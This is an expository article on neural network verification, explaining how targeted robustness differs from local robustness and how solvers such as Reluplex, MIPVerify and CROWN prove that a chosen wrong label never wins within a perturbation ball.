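# Proving that a neural network never predicts a chosen wrong label within a perturbation ball

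## Classifiers, perturbation balls and what a verifier does

A neural network classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. It might label a photograph "cat" or "lorry", or a set of readings about a nearby aircraft "turn left" or "stay on course". Sometimes a very small change to the input changes the label. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that, for a given network and input, no change below a stated size can do this. Most of their work concerns full stability, where the label must not change at all. A targeted robustness proof shows only that no input within the stated distance receives one chosen wrong label, so other mistakes remain possible. Checking this weaker guarantee is sometimes faster than checking full stability and sometimes slower.

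### Scores and neurons

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns m scores (also called logits), one per label. The network predicts the label with the highest score. Many networks end with softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a verifier can leave it out. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), which introduced targeted robustness, does this. A few networks choose the lowest score instead. For example, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft that is often used as a test case, issues the advisory with the lowest score.

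Layers of neurons compute the scores from the input. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The most important activation function here is the ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The weighted sums are linear and easy to reason about, so nearly all the difficulty of verifying a ReLU network comes from the ReLUs.

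### The perturbation ball

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. A colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive it divided by 255. If ε = 2/255, the perturbation ball around a photograph x contains every image x′ in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. The L∞ norm, written ‖x′ − x‖∞, measures this distance as the largest change in any single value. Each of the 3,072 values can change independently within its limit, so the "ball" is geometrically a box.

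Even at ε = 1/255, where each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down, the box can hold 3^3072 different images. That number has more than 1,400 digits, so checking every image is infeasible. Other norms give balls of other shapes. Gopinath and colleagues ran their proofs on L1 balls, which limit the total size of the changes, because their solver could not express Euclidean distance.

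An adversarial example is an input inside the ball to which the network gives a different label than it gives the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in 2013. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an input that gets any wrong label, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Both kinds commonly use gradients. The attacker computes how the scores respond to each input value, takes a small step toward misclassification, and repeats. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also moves the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

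A failed attack doesn't prove that there is no counterexample, because one may exist but be hard to find. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verifiers, included a set of 60 queries, some with counterexamples that its designers had hidden from gradient attacks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that SuperSimple, a baseline tool that relies on PGD to find counterexamples, found none of these counterexamples, while the verifier α,β-CROWN found 45.

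The property that excludes every adversarial example in the ball is local robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write it as follows, up to the names of the variables:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here argmax stands for the label with the highest score, and the label on the right-hand side is the original label, y. The formula doesn't require y to be correct, so a network that labels a lorry as a cat throughout the ball is locally robust there. The property concerns one input at a time. No useful classifier could satisfy it for all inputs, as Gopinath and colleagues point out, because two nearly identical inputs on either side of a legitimate border between labels should get different labels.

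### From proof to search

A verifier checks a claim about every input in the ball by searching for a counterexample. For local robustness, a counterexample is an input in the ball for which some wrong label scores at least as high as y (counting a tie as a failure). The verifier has to find such an input or show that there is none. In VNN-COMP, the specification file also defines the counterexample, and for local robustness it lists one alternative for each wrong label, joined by "or". With ten labels, the verifier must exclude all nine alternatives to prove robustness.

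A verifier can return four answers. "Satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists, so the property is false. "Unsatisfiable" means that none exists, so the property is proved. "Unknown" means that the method finished without reaching a conclusion, and "timeout" means that it ran out of time; neither gives any information about the network. The competition awards 10 points for a correct "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", awards none for "unknown" or "timeout", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

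Anyone can check a satisfiable answer by running the network on the input that the verifier returns. But because computers round, two programs running the same network can disagree about which of two nearly equal scores is higher. In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to lie exactly inside the ball. If the outputs meet the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but its answer cannot overturn another verifier's claim of a proof. An unsatisfiable answer comes with no input to check, so one has to trust the verifier. One longer-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is to require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

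A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. VNN-COMP distinguishes exact analysis, which is sound and complete, from over-approximative analysis, which is sound but incomplete. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reproduce a typical completeness claim from the developers of the tool PyRAT, that on ReLU networks it "will always give a true or false result given enough time". The time needed can be very long, because verification is NP-complete even for simple networks and no known algorithm avoids running times that explode on the worst cases.

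Soundness is a property of the algorithm, and the code that implements it can still have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

### Undecided neurons, relaxation, branch and bound

A verifier can replace a ReLU with a linear formula if the ReLU's input z keeps the same sign as the image varies over the ball. If z ranges from 0.2 to 1, the ReLU always outputs z, and if z ranges from −1 to −0.2, it always outputs 0. If z ranges from −1 to 1, no single linear formula gives the correct output over the whole range.

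Suppose further that the original label's lead over some wrong label works out as

lead = 0.5 − z + ReLU(z)

where the plain z reaches the output by another path through the network. The wrong label is excluded if the lead stays above zero. One way to settle this is to split. When z is 0 or more, ReLU(z) equals z, and the lead is 0.5. When z is 0 or less, ReLU(z) is 0, and the lead is 0.5 − z, which is at least 0.5. Each case is linear, and the proof is complete. The trouble is the number of cases, since every further undecided neuron can double it. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and if all of them were undecided there could be 2 to the power 300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

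A relaxation avoids the split by letting the neuron produce outputs that a real ReLU can't. The crudest version allows any output from 0 to 1, whatever z is. The lowest possible lead is then 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −0.5, so the proof fails. The counterexample has z = 1 and an output of 0, but it is spurious because a real ReLU outputs 1 there. Any proof on the relaxation also holds for the network, because the relaxation includes everything the network can compute.

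Better relaxations keep some of the link between z and the output by bounding the output between two straight lines. A flat lower line at 0 again gives a bound of −0.5 on the lead. A lower line of slope 1 keeps the output at or above z, which raises the bound to 0.5 and proves the property without any split. α,β-CROWN therefore uses gradient ascent to tighten its bounds. In a network with thousands of undecided neurons, though, the slack adds up from layer to layer, and even good slopes may not be enough to prove the property.

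Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the lead over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the verifier stops. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron, splits the query into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, and computes a new bound for each. Within each case that neuron is exactly linear, and the extra condition often tightens the bounds on other neurons. The verifier closes cases with a positive bound and splits the rest further. If every case is closed, the answer is unsatisfiable. If the verifier finds a real violating input, the answer is satisfiable. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input box instead of the neurons can work better. Small balls also make verification easier because more ReLUs are decided from the start.

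How much the splitting adds depends on the network. SuperSimple does no splitting. It attacks with PGD, tries two kinds of linear bound, and then stops. On a set of malware classifiers in the 2026 competition, it proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On networks for CIFAR-100, a photograph collection with 100 labels, it proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The CIFAR-100 comparison is somewhat unfair to simple bounds, because the designers of the set had already removed the images that a basic linear bound can handle.

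### What verifiers can handle now

These tools now routinely handle small networks and quite often handle networks with a few million parameters. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries (about 13,000 parameters per network) within a limit of 116 seconds per query; some of these queries once took days. The best tool settled 80% of queries on CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 89% on a 3.6-million-parameter network for the larger TinyImageNet images, with 100 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties let only a single pixel vary.

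Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of queries at ε = 1/255 on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Another tool, ACT, had a reported score of 100%, but almost none of the queries have counterexamples, so the set would hardly expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs. The training run also matters. Le and Cao trained ten networks for handwritten digits that differed only in their random seed and were almost equally accurate. At ε = 0.007, the share of test images with a robustness proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao also interpret the 2025 results as showing that α,β-CROWN solves few additional queries after about five minutes.

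### Why ask about a single label

Full local robustness often does not hold. The 2026 competition drew one of its sets from networks specially trained to be provable. One of them, a CIFAR-10 classifier for ε = 8/255, labels 57.19% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.49%. Only 1.34% of the queries timed out, so for roughly a fifth of the test images, the network classifies the image correctly but a counterexample exists. A faster verifier would find these counterexamples sooner but could not certify the images.

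Whether that "no" matters depends on which wrong label turned up. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose network classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. Mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable, because the car can make that mistake without breaking a traffic rule. The designers want to rule out confusing green with red in either direction. If the network classifies some image in the ball around a green light as yellow, local robustness fails there. It may still be possible to prove that the network never predicts red in that ball, once we define what that requires of the scores. Ruling out the opposite mistake needs a separate query, with a ball around a picture of a red light and green as the target label. People who know what the car will do with each answer have to choose the target, because the network's weights don't encode which mistakes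 are dangerous.

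## What it can mean that a label is never reached

Suppose the ball around a picture of a green light contains an image for which the network scores yellow highest, red second and green lowest. The network predicts yellow, so one could say that it has not confused green with red. But it scores red above green, which could also be the confusion the designers wanted to exclude. Some researchers call a network robust against the target "red" if it never predicts red in the ball. Others require that it never score red as high as green, a stricter condition that fewer networks meet.

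### Three conditions on the scores

Let B be the perturbation ball, y the original label, t the target label, and f_k(x′) the score of label k at the input x′.

- **Local robustness:** for every x′ in B and every label k other than y, f_y(x′) > f_k(x′).
- **Pairwise property for t:** for every x′ in B, f_y(x′) > f_t(x′).
- **Never-predicted property for t:** for every x′ in B there is a label l with f_l(x′) > f_t(x′).

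The inequalities are strict, so a tie counts as a failure in all three.

In the never-predicted property, the label l that outscores t can change from one input to the next. If t is red, for example, green may outscore it at one image and yellow at another. The property would be stronger if "there is a label l" came before "for every x′", because one fixed label would then have to outscore t throughout the ball.

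An input violates the pairwise property as soon as f_t(x′) ≥ f_y(x′), but it violates the never-predicted property only if t scores at least as high as every other label, which takes nine inequalities when there are ten labels. The image with yellow first, red second and green last violates local robustness and the pairwise property for red, but not the never-predicted property for red.

Local robustness implies the pairwise property, because if y outscores every other label at x′, it outscores t in particular. The pairwise property implies the never-predicted property, because if y outscores t at x′, then y can serve as the label l. A counterexample to any of these properties also refutes the properties that imply it, so an input at which t has the highest score refutes all three.

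The three properties are equivalent when there are only two labels, since y is then the only label that could outscore t, but they can differ when there are three or more.

### A network with two hidden neurons

A network with one input and three labels is enough to show that neither implication reverses. The input is a single number x and the unperturbed input is 0, so the ball of radius ε is the interval from −ε to ε. The two hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and at most one of them is nonzero at any input. The labels are a, b and t, and the same letters stand for their scores:

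a = 1.1 − 2·h1 − 0.9·h2

b = 1 − 0.9·h1 − 2·h2

t = 0

At x = 0 the scores are 1.1, 1 and 0, so a is the original label and b is a close second.

To the right of 0, h1 equals x and h2 is 0, so a = 1.1 − 2x and b = 1 − 0.9x. The score of a falls faster and equals the score of b at x = 1/11. It reaches 0, the score of t, at x = 0.55, while the score of b reaches 0 only at x = 10/9.

To the left of 0, at distance u from 0, the score of a is 1.1 − 0.9u and the score of b is 1 − 2u. The score of a starts higher and falls more slowly, so it stays above the score of b. The score of b reaches 0 at u = 0.5, and the score of a does so at u = 11/9.

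| Input x | a | b | t | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | a |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | a |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0 | b |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.46 | 0 | b |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | b |
| 1.2 | −1.3 | −0.08 | 0 | t |

Each property holds up to the distance at which its first violation appears on either side:

- Local robustness holds for ε below 1/11, or about 0.09, where b draws level with a.
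- The pairwise property for t holds for ε below 0.55, where t draws level with a.
- The never-predicted property for t holds for ε below 10/9, or about 1.11. Beyond that point on the right, t outscores both a and b. On the left the same happens a little later, at 11/9.

At ε = 0.3 the pairwise property holds, because the score of a never falls below 0.5, but local robustness fails, because the network predicts b at x = 0.3. So the pairwise property does not imply local robustness. At ε = 1 only the never-predicted property holds. The score of b is at least 0.1 everywhere to the right of 0 and the score of a is at least 0.2 everywhere to the left, so the network never predicts t. The pairwise property fails because the score of a is −0.9 at x = 1. So the never-predicted property does not imply the pairwise property.

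When ε = 1, neither a nor b outscores t over the whole interval, because only b does at x = 1 and only a does at x = −1. A verifier that compared t with one fixed rival could prove safety up to ε = 0.55 with a and up to ε = 0.5 with b. For larger ε, it has to let the rival change across the interval, which makes the never-predicted property harder to prove.

### From single labels to all of them

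Checking every wrong label separately amounts to checking local robustness, and this is true for both targeted properties. For any network and any ball, the following three statements are equivalent:

1. The network is locally robust on the ball.
2. The pairwise property holds for every wrong label.
3. The never-predicted property holds for every wrong label.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent because they differ only in the order of "for every input" and "for every wrong label", which does not affect the meaning. Statement 2 implies statement 3 because, for each label, the pairwise property implies the never-predicted property.

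Finally, statement 3 implies statement 1. At any input in the ball, at least one label has the highest score, because the list of labels is finite. By statement 3, each wrong label scores strictly lower than some other label there, so no wrong label can have the highest score, even in a tie. Hence y scores strictly higher than every other label.

In *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), Wan, Zhang and colleagues state as a proposition that local robustness is equivalent to the pairwise properties. They call this straightforward and add that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated it before. In 2017, Gopinath and colleagues had already stated the direction of the equivalence that a verifier needs, namely that a region is completely safe if the query for every wrong label is unsatisfiable.

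In the two-neuron network, b is also a wrong label. Its pairwise property fails at radius 1/11, where b's score equals a's. Its never-predicted property fails there too, because b then ties for the highest score. The local radius is 1/11, which is the smaller of the two pairwise radii (1/11 and 0.55) and also of the two never-predicted radii (1/11 and 10/9).

The two radii for b agree because b is the nearest wrong label. As the ball grows, some wrong label is the first to tie with y. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with the input, so no other wrong label can score above y at that radius. The tied label therefore shares the highest score and violates both targeted properties at the same radius. A label further away can overtake y where a third label already scores higher than both, so the two definitions can disagree about it. This can happen only on balls where local robustness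 has failed, but those are the balls for which people want a targeted guarantee.

MIPVerify is a verifier that can compute the smallest perturbation that makes a network assign a chosen label. Its tutorial notebook shows the effect on an image of a handwritten 7. The smallest L∞ distance at which the example network classifies the image as an 8 is 0.104, and for a 9 it is 0.046. The smallest distance for any of the nine wrong labels is also 0.046, so 9 is the nearest wrong label and its pairwise radius must also be 0.046. For 8, the never-predicted radius is 0.104, but the pairwise radius could lie anywhere from 0.046 to 0.104. Finding it would require a different query, for the smallest distance at which 8 scores as high as 7.

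The equivalence also allows two ways to write the alternatives in a local robustness query, which has one alternative for each wrong label. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) requires the wrong label to have the maximum output, which takes nine inequalities when there are ten labels. A single inequality, f_k(x′) ≥ f_y(x′), would also work. The two versions can admit different inputs for a particular wrong label, but they admit the same inputs when all the alternatives are combined.

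### One name for different properties

The confusion goes back to *DeepSafe*. In the abstract, Gopinath and colleagues define targeted robustness as a guarantee that the network maps no input in the region to the target label, which is the never-predicted property. But the query they give their solver searches for an input at which the target scores at least as high as the region's label, so it checks the pairwise property.

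The proofs by Gopinath and colleagues still establish the property defined in the abstract, because the pairwise property is stronger. Their counterexamples need not refute it. They note that the target does not necessarily have the highest score at an input the solver finds, so the input "need not be a targeted adversarial example" for that label. On the two-neuron network with ε = 1, their query could return x = 0.6, where t outscores a but the network predicts b.

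Researchers at East China Normal University and ShanghaiTech University have used the term "j-robust" for both definitions. In 2020, Wan and colleagues called a network j-robust if label j scores below the original label at every input in the ball, which is the pairwise property. In 2021, *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Guo, Wan and colleagues, called a network j-robust if it never predicts j in the ball. The two papers share four authors, and both present the decomposition as not having been stated before.

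The change does not undermine the method in either paper. Both use an algorithm that checks the wrong labels one at a time and stops at the first counterexample. The algorithm is meant to decide local robustness, and by the equivalence above it can use either targeted property to do so. But the change can affect results for individual labels, since a network that is "8-robust" in the 2021 sense may not be "8-robust" in the 2020 sense.

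The later definition fits the motivation that Guo and colleagues give, which is a self-driving car whose network passes its predicted labels to a controller. Mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable, but mistaking it for a car is not. If the controller receives only the predicted label, it doesn't matter whether "car" scored higher than "dog" on an image that the network labelled "cat". It could matter in a system that also uses the ranking of the other labels, such as one that shows a person the two most likely answers.

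Definitions based on the predicted label lead to the never-predicted property. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines targeted local robustness as requiring that at every input some label scores strictly higher than the target. On the same page, the formula for ordinary local robustness has its quantifiers in the wrong order. It requires that at every input some label scores at least as high as all others, which is true of every network because a finite list of scores always has a maximum. The accompanying text gives the intended meaning, in which the same label must have the highest score throughout the region.

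In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) treat an attack as targeted if it must make the classifier predict a chosen wrong label. If no such attack exists within the perturbation ball, the classifier never predicts that label there. They prove that deciding whether a targeted attack exists is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, as it is for untargeted attacks, so choosing the label in advance doesn't put the problem in a lower worst-case complexity class.

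*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter condition than the pairwise property under almost the same name, "Targeted ε-Robustness". It considers a set of inputs in which only some chosen features vary and computes an interval of possible scores for each label. The condition requires the lowest possible score of the original label to exceed the highest possible score of the target. This implies the pairwise property on that set, but the pairwise property does not imply the condition, because the two extremes may occur at different inputs.

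The two-neuron network shows the gap if b is the target. Over the ball of radius ε, the lowest score of a is 1.1 − 2ε, at the right-hand end, and the highest score of b is 1, at the centre. The two score intervals are therefore separate only for ε below 0.05, but a outscores b at every input for ε up to 1/11. At ε = 0.07, for instance, the score of a falls to 0.96 at the right-hand end, which is less than 1, but b scores only 0.937 there. Wang and colleagues describe the guarantee in words as showing that the perturbation cannot flip the classification to the target. As with *DeepSafe*, the proofs are valid for the weaker property in the description, but a failed check gives little information about whether that property holds.

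### Before comparing two results

The word "targeted" in a paper's title or abstract does not show which property its verifier checked. The reader has to check in the query whether a counterexample requires the target to beat only the original label or every other label. Suppose one verifier certifies 60% of a set of images against a target label and another certifies 70%. If the first checked the pairwise property and the second the never-predicted property, the second rate may be higher only because the never-predicted property holds for more of the images. Their running times would not be comparable either, since the two tools searched for different things.

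The answers themselves are partly convertible:

| Answer | Pairwise property for t | Never-predicted property for t |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise query unsatisfiable | proved | proved |
| Pairwise query satisfiable | refuted | open, unless t has the highest score at the returned input |
| Never-predicted query unsatisfiable | open | proved |
| Never-predicted query satisfiable | refuted | refuted |

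When a pairwise query is satisfiable, running the network on the resulting input shows which label scores highest. If it is the target, the input refutes both the pairwise property and the never-predicted property. If it is a third label, the input refutes local robustness and the pairwise property, but the never-predicted property needs a separate query.

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath and colleagues checked ten regions in their experiments on handwritten digits. In eight of them, the solver found a counterexample for each of the nine wrong labels. In the other two, it found one for every wrong label except the one that scored lowest at the centre. These 88 satisfiable answers alone establish only that at least one wrong label reaches the top score in each region. The others may have overtaken the correct label without ever being the network's answer, so the answers don't show that small perturbations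 can make the network read these digits as almost anything. Some of the counterexamples do show the network giving a wrong answer, including images of a 1 that it reads as an 8, a 4 and a 3.

Another, smaller difference that can change a result is which label the target has to stay below. Wang and colleagues use the true class instead of the network's own label for the centre, and Gopinath and colleagues use the label shared by the training examples in a region. If the network mislabels the centre, a pairwise check against the correct label fails there for at least one target, but a check against the network's own label may succeed. The never-predicted property doesn't involve this comparison label, so for that property the choice affects only which labels count as wrong.

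The two papers also treat ties differently. Wan and colleagues (2020) count an input as an adversarial example if two labels share the highest score. Guo and colleagues (2021) give such an input the label that comes first in the network's list. In the two-neuron network with ε exactly 1/11, a and b tie at the right-hand end of the interval. If a comes first in the list, the network is locally robust at this radius under Guo and colleagues' rule but not under Wan and colleagues' rule.

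A fixed rule for ties gives every input exactly one label, so local robustness still holds exactly when the network never predicts any wrong label. The strict pairwise property is no longer equivalent to local robustness, because it fails at a tie even if the rule breaks the tie in favor of y. A verifier that counts every tie as a failure may reject a ball that another convention would accept, but anything it proves holds under either convention.

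## Proving that the target never outscores the original label

The pairwise property for a target label t fails at an input x′ if f_t(x′) ≥ f_y(x′). A verifier can express this with a single number, the original label's lead over the target (many papers call it the margin):

lead(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_t(x′)

The property holds exactly when the lead, the original label's score minus the target's, is positive everywhere in the perturbation ball. The scores of the other labels don't matter. Three kinds of verifier can check that the lead stays positive. A constraint solver searches the ball for an input whose lead is zero or less, a mixed-integer program computes the smallest lead in the ball, and bound propagation computes a lower bound on the lead.

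### Two scores, one linear function

The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLUs, so each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons' outputs plus a constant. Write h for the list of those outputs. If f_y = w_y·h + b_y and f_t = w_t·h + b_t, then

lead = (w_y − w_t)·h + (b_y − b_t)

The lead is again a weighted sum plus a constant, so a verifier can replace the last layer with a single neuron that computes the lead exactly.

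Take a network with one input x and a ball that runs from −1 to 1 around the unperturbed input 0. It has two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the two scores are

f_y = 0.25 + 4·h1

f_t = 3·h1 + 2·h2

so that lead = 0.25 + h1 − 2·h2.

| Input x | h1 | h2 | f_y | f_t | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
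| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 4 | 0.25 |

The lead is a straight line between neighbouring rows, so its smallest value is 0.25 and the pairwise property holds.

Now suppose a verifier bounds the two scores separately. Over the ball, f_y ranges from 0.25 to 4.25 and f_t from 0 to 4. The lowest f_y minus the highest f_t is −3.75, so this comparison can't prove that f_t stays below f_y. Both ranges are exact, so tighter bounds on each score would not help. The comparison fails because it pairs values from different inputs: f_y is lowest when x is 0 or less, while f_t is highest at x = 1, where f_y is also highest. Both scores contain the term 3·h1, which varies by 3 over the ball, and subtracting the scores before bounding them cancels it. If the shared term were 300·h1, the separate comparison would give −300.75, but f_y would still exceed f_t by at least 0.25.

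Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the bound-propagation method CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Their certificate for a target label bounds the two labels' scores separately and requires the lower bound on the original label's score to exceed the upper bound on the target's. They note in a footnote that bounding the difference between the scores, by subtracting one label's last-layer weights from the other's, can improve the result.

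### Constraint solving

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. For the example network, the solver receives the following query, where z1 and z2 are the inputs to the two ReLUs:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1

z1 = x and z2 = x − 0.5

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

0.25 + h1 − 2·h2 ≤ 0

Only the third line is not linear, and Reluplex leaves it out at first. It treats z and h as separate variables, requires only that h is not negative, and finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. One solution is x = 0, z1 = 0, h1 = 0, z2 = −0.5 and h2 = 0.125. The network can't produce these values, since ReLU(−0.5) is 0. The solver then repairs the mismatched pair by changing either h2 or z2. This may break another constraint, which the solver repairs next. If all constraints then hold, including the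 ReLUs, x is a real counterexample. After repairing the same pair five times, the solver splits the query into two cases, one where that ReLU is active (z ≥ 0) and one where it is inactive (z ≤ 0). Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment.

Between repairs, the solver tightens the range of each variable. In the example this settles the query without a split:

1. Since h1 is at least 0, the last constraint requires 2·h2 ≥ 0.25, so h2 ≥ 0.125.
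2. A ReLU with a positive output is active. Hence h2 = x − 0.5, and x ≥ 0.625.
3. Then z1 is positive too, so h1 = x.
4. The lead is now 0.25 + x − 2·(x − 0.5) = 1.25 − x. As x is at most 1, the lead is at least 0.25 and cannot be 0 or less. The query is unsatisfiable.

These deductions start from the output, where assuming that the target's score reaches the original label's is enough to decide both neurons. The solver can't start this way on the query for full local robustness, because that query joins its alternatives by "or", so no particular inequality has to hold. It must first pick a wrong label.

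Larger networks usually need splits, but often far fewer than the number of neurons suggests. Katz and colleagues often observed on the ACAS Xu networks that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening decided the rest. The size of the ball still had a large effect on proof time. For one of their test inputs, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours (14,560 seconds) at radius 0.1.

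Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the default. DeepSoI adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLUs and tries to reduce this total to zero, at which point it has found a counterexample. Marabou also recomputes the neurons' ranges with CROWN-style bounds every time the search reaches a new case. A user can enter a linear condition on the outputs as one line of Python. The paper's example tests whether the first output can be at most half the second, which would be a pairwise query without the factor of one half.

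Marabou can also produce a certificate for an unsatisfiable answer. In the example, once both neurons are known to be active, the certificate could use the equation lead + x = 1.25. The query requires lead ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1, so anyone can add the two bounds and see that the left-hand side is at most 1, which contradicts the equation. A full certificate contains one such equation for every case in the search, along with justifications for the bounds the solver derived. Certificate production works with only some of Marabou's features and, as of version 2.0, not with parallel solving.

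### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program asks for the smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the encoding behind MIPVerify. A decided neuron needs only a linear equation. For an undecided neuron whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

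h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities give h = 0, so the neuron is inactive. If a = 1, the second and fourth give h = z, so the neuron is active.

In the example, z1 lies between −1 and 1 and z2 between −1.5 and 0.5, so the program has two such variables, a1 and a2. The quantity to minimise is the lead, 0.25 + h1 − 2·h2. A solver usually begins by letting a1 and a2 take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Its minimum is −0.25, at x = 0 with h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.25. This solution is spurious, since h2 is really 0 there, so the solver branches on a2:

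- With a2 = 0, h2 is 0, and the lead is at least 0.25.
- With a2 = 1, h2 equals x − 0.5, so x is at least 0.5. Since h1 is at least x, the lead is at least 1.25 − x, which is no less than 0.25.

The smallest lead is 0.25, so the solver has proved the property. It also returns an input with this lead, which shows how close the target comes to overtaking the original label. Someone who needs only a yes or no can stop the solver as soon as its lower bound rises above zero or it finds an input with a lead of zero or less.

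Tjeng and colleagues use their encoding for two other problems, checking whether the ball contains any misclassified input and finding how far away the nearest one is. Their version for a chosen target tests whether the network ever predicts that target within the ball. The pairwise version, which compares only the target's score with the original label's, is simpler to write down because the quantity to minimise is linear.

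The bounds l and u strongly affect the running time. MIPVerify first computes them by interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose, then uses linear programming only for neurons that are still undecided. On one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, a full robustness check averaged 3.52 seconds per image. The average rose to 57.96 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all valid images instead of those in the ball, not counting about an hour of preparation shared by all the images. They also compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, but different training. The check took 3.52 seconds on the network with about 121 undecided neurons per image and 135.74 seconds on the one with about 546.

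General-purpose solvers had done less well in earlier experiments. In the *Reluplex* experiments, the commercial solver Gurobi settled three of eight queries on ACAS Xu networks and reached the four-hour limit on the rest, while Reluplex settled all eight. Tjeng and colleagues later reported that MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest targeted perturbation on digit classifiers. Neither approach is better on every query. Marabou 2.0 can optionally hand the encoded problem to Gurobi, because Wu and colleagues consider the two solvers' strengths complementary.

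### Bound propagation with branch and bound

CROWN doesn't search for an input at all. It bounds each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and works backwards from the lead to the input. In the example:

1. It computes the range of each neuron's input over the ball, here −1 to 1 for z1 and −1.5 to 0.5 for z2.
2. It bounds the ReLUs. For h2, the line through the two ends of the range gives h2 ≤ 0.25·(x + 1). For h1, any line with a slope α between 0 and 1 gives h1 ≥ α·x.
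3. It substitutes these lines into the lead. A neuron with a positive weight needs its lower line and one with a negative weight its upper line, so that the result can only be too low:

lead ≥ 0.25 + α·x − 0.5·(x + 1) = −0.25 + (α − 0.5)·x

4. It minimises this linear function over the ball. For an L∞ ball, the minimum is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Here that is −0.25 − |α − 0.5|.

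In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the third step for each layer until only the input remains.

The bound depends on α. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives α = 1 and a bound of −0.75. A later version, α-CROWN, optimises the slopes. The best choice here is α = 0.5, which gives a bound of −0.25, the same as the linear program gave before branching. The bound is still negative, so α,β-CROWN has to split.

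Suppose it picks the first neuron. If z1 ≤ 0, then x is at most 0 and both ReLUs output 0, so the lead is exactly 0.25. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x, and z2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The upper line for h2 over this shorter range is 0.5·x, and

lead ≥ 0.25 + x − 2·(0.5·x) = 0.25

Both cases have a positive bound, so one split completes the proof.

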